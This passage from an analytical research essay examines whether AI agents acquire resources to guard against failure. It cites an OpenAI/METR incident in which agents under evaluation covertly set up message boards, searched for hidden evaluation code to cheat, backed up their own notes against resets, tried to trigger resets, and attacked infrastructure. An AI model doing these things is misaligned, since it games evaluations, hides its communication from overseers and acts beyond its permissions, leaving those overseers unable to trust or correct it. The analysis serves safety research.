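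The belief was false, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. The agents could have submitted the answers they had. OpenAI says that none of their efforts improved their score. By the break-even rule, the access was not worth a single step, because it removed none of the agents' risk. How much an agent acquires depends on how likely it thinks it is to fail, and it can be badly wrong about that.

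OpenAI unintentionally deleted an earlier version of the message board in early July, while rebuilding a server that the agents' activity had overloaded. New agents created another within days. METR's timeline suggests that copies of the same model, in the same situation, separately reached the same idea, rather than acting as a group to restore a resource they had lost. The agents that built the new board started after the deletion, and the one that set up the main board did not know that others had begun exchanging messages elsewhere about five hours earlier.

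Training may have contributed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes the behaviour began when agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. Complex cheating, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code, also increased during that run, and training then reinforced it. This is stronger evidence than the ROME case provides that rewards can strengthen a search for forbidden access. However, the access helped agents cheat rather than do their work more reliably.

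The incident also includes the clearest examples of agents keeping spare resources. The virtual computers they worked on sometimes reset without warning, which erased recent work and returned an agent's memory to an earlier state. METR reports that agents seem to have begun saving copies of their notes on the message board so the notes would survive resets. They also built an automatic system to record when resets happened. One agent offered to watch over another's copy of a shared file if the other did the same, apparently in case either crashed. When a different shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer, another agent announced a deadline for objections, then restored the file from its own copy.

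These backups fit the objection well, because the danger was visible, copies were easy to make, and a copy could prevent the loss. But the investigation does not compare agents that faced many resets with those that faced few, so it cannot show that a higher risk led to more backups. Some agents even tried to cause resets, hoping this would help them cheat.

The discount argument also assumes that a failed attempt yields nothing. On the board, other agents could use what a failed agent left behind. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. An agent that shares its discoveries has less reason to discount them for its own unreliability, if it values other agents' success.

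Agents on the board also recruited others for experiments likely to end the recruits' runs. They sought agents that had little budget left, but one that still had a large budget agreed because it thought its own attempt was already spoiled. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote in its reasoning. An agent that expects to fail loses little if its run ends, as in the calculations about threats to stop an agent.

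The incident is weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

### What the tests leave fixed

The case for defensive acquisition depends on the failure rate, how much a resource would reduce it, and what the agent must give up to get the resource. None of these tests varies any of these factors in steps and measures how much the agent acquires. In ToolPrivBench, every narrow tool fails once, every broad tool works, and each takes one call. *Instrumental Choices* opens or blocks the official route and makes the shortcut useful or useless, but tries no intermediate values. Ma and colleagues also varied how long faults lasted, but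 measured whether agents kept required safeguards, not whether they acquired new resources. Ding and colleagues did vary what an agent gave up to take a precaution, but the precaution was a quick check of a file's format.

The earlier calculations show what a fuller test could look for. Take the running example of a resource that costs 20 steps and halves the reducible hazard in a 200-step task with one reward at the end. An agent that weighed its reward against its chance of finishing would behave differently from one that simply sought more access after each error:

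| Change to the test | Agent that weighs its chances | Agent that reacts to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the hazard from 0.1% to 1%, with no fee | Acquires the resource in both cases | Acquires it more often at 1% |
| Charge a tenth of the reward, at hazards of 0.1%, 1% and 5% | Acquires it only at 1% | Acquires it most often at 5% |
| Cut the reducible share of the hazard from 80% to 10% | Stops acquiring it | Carries on |
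| Offer it with only 30 steps left | Declines | Acquires it if an error has just occurred |

The second row is the most informative because a simple habit is unlikely to produce a peak at the middle hazard. By the usual statistical standards, the test would need about 140 runs in each condition to distinguish an acquisition rate of 5% from one of 15%, whereas *Instrumental Choices* gave each model 21 runs per variant.
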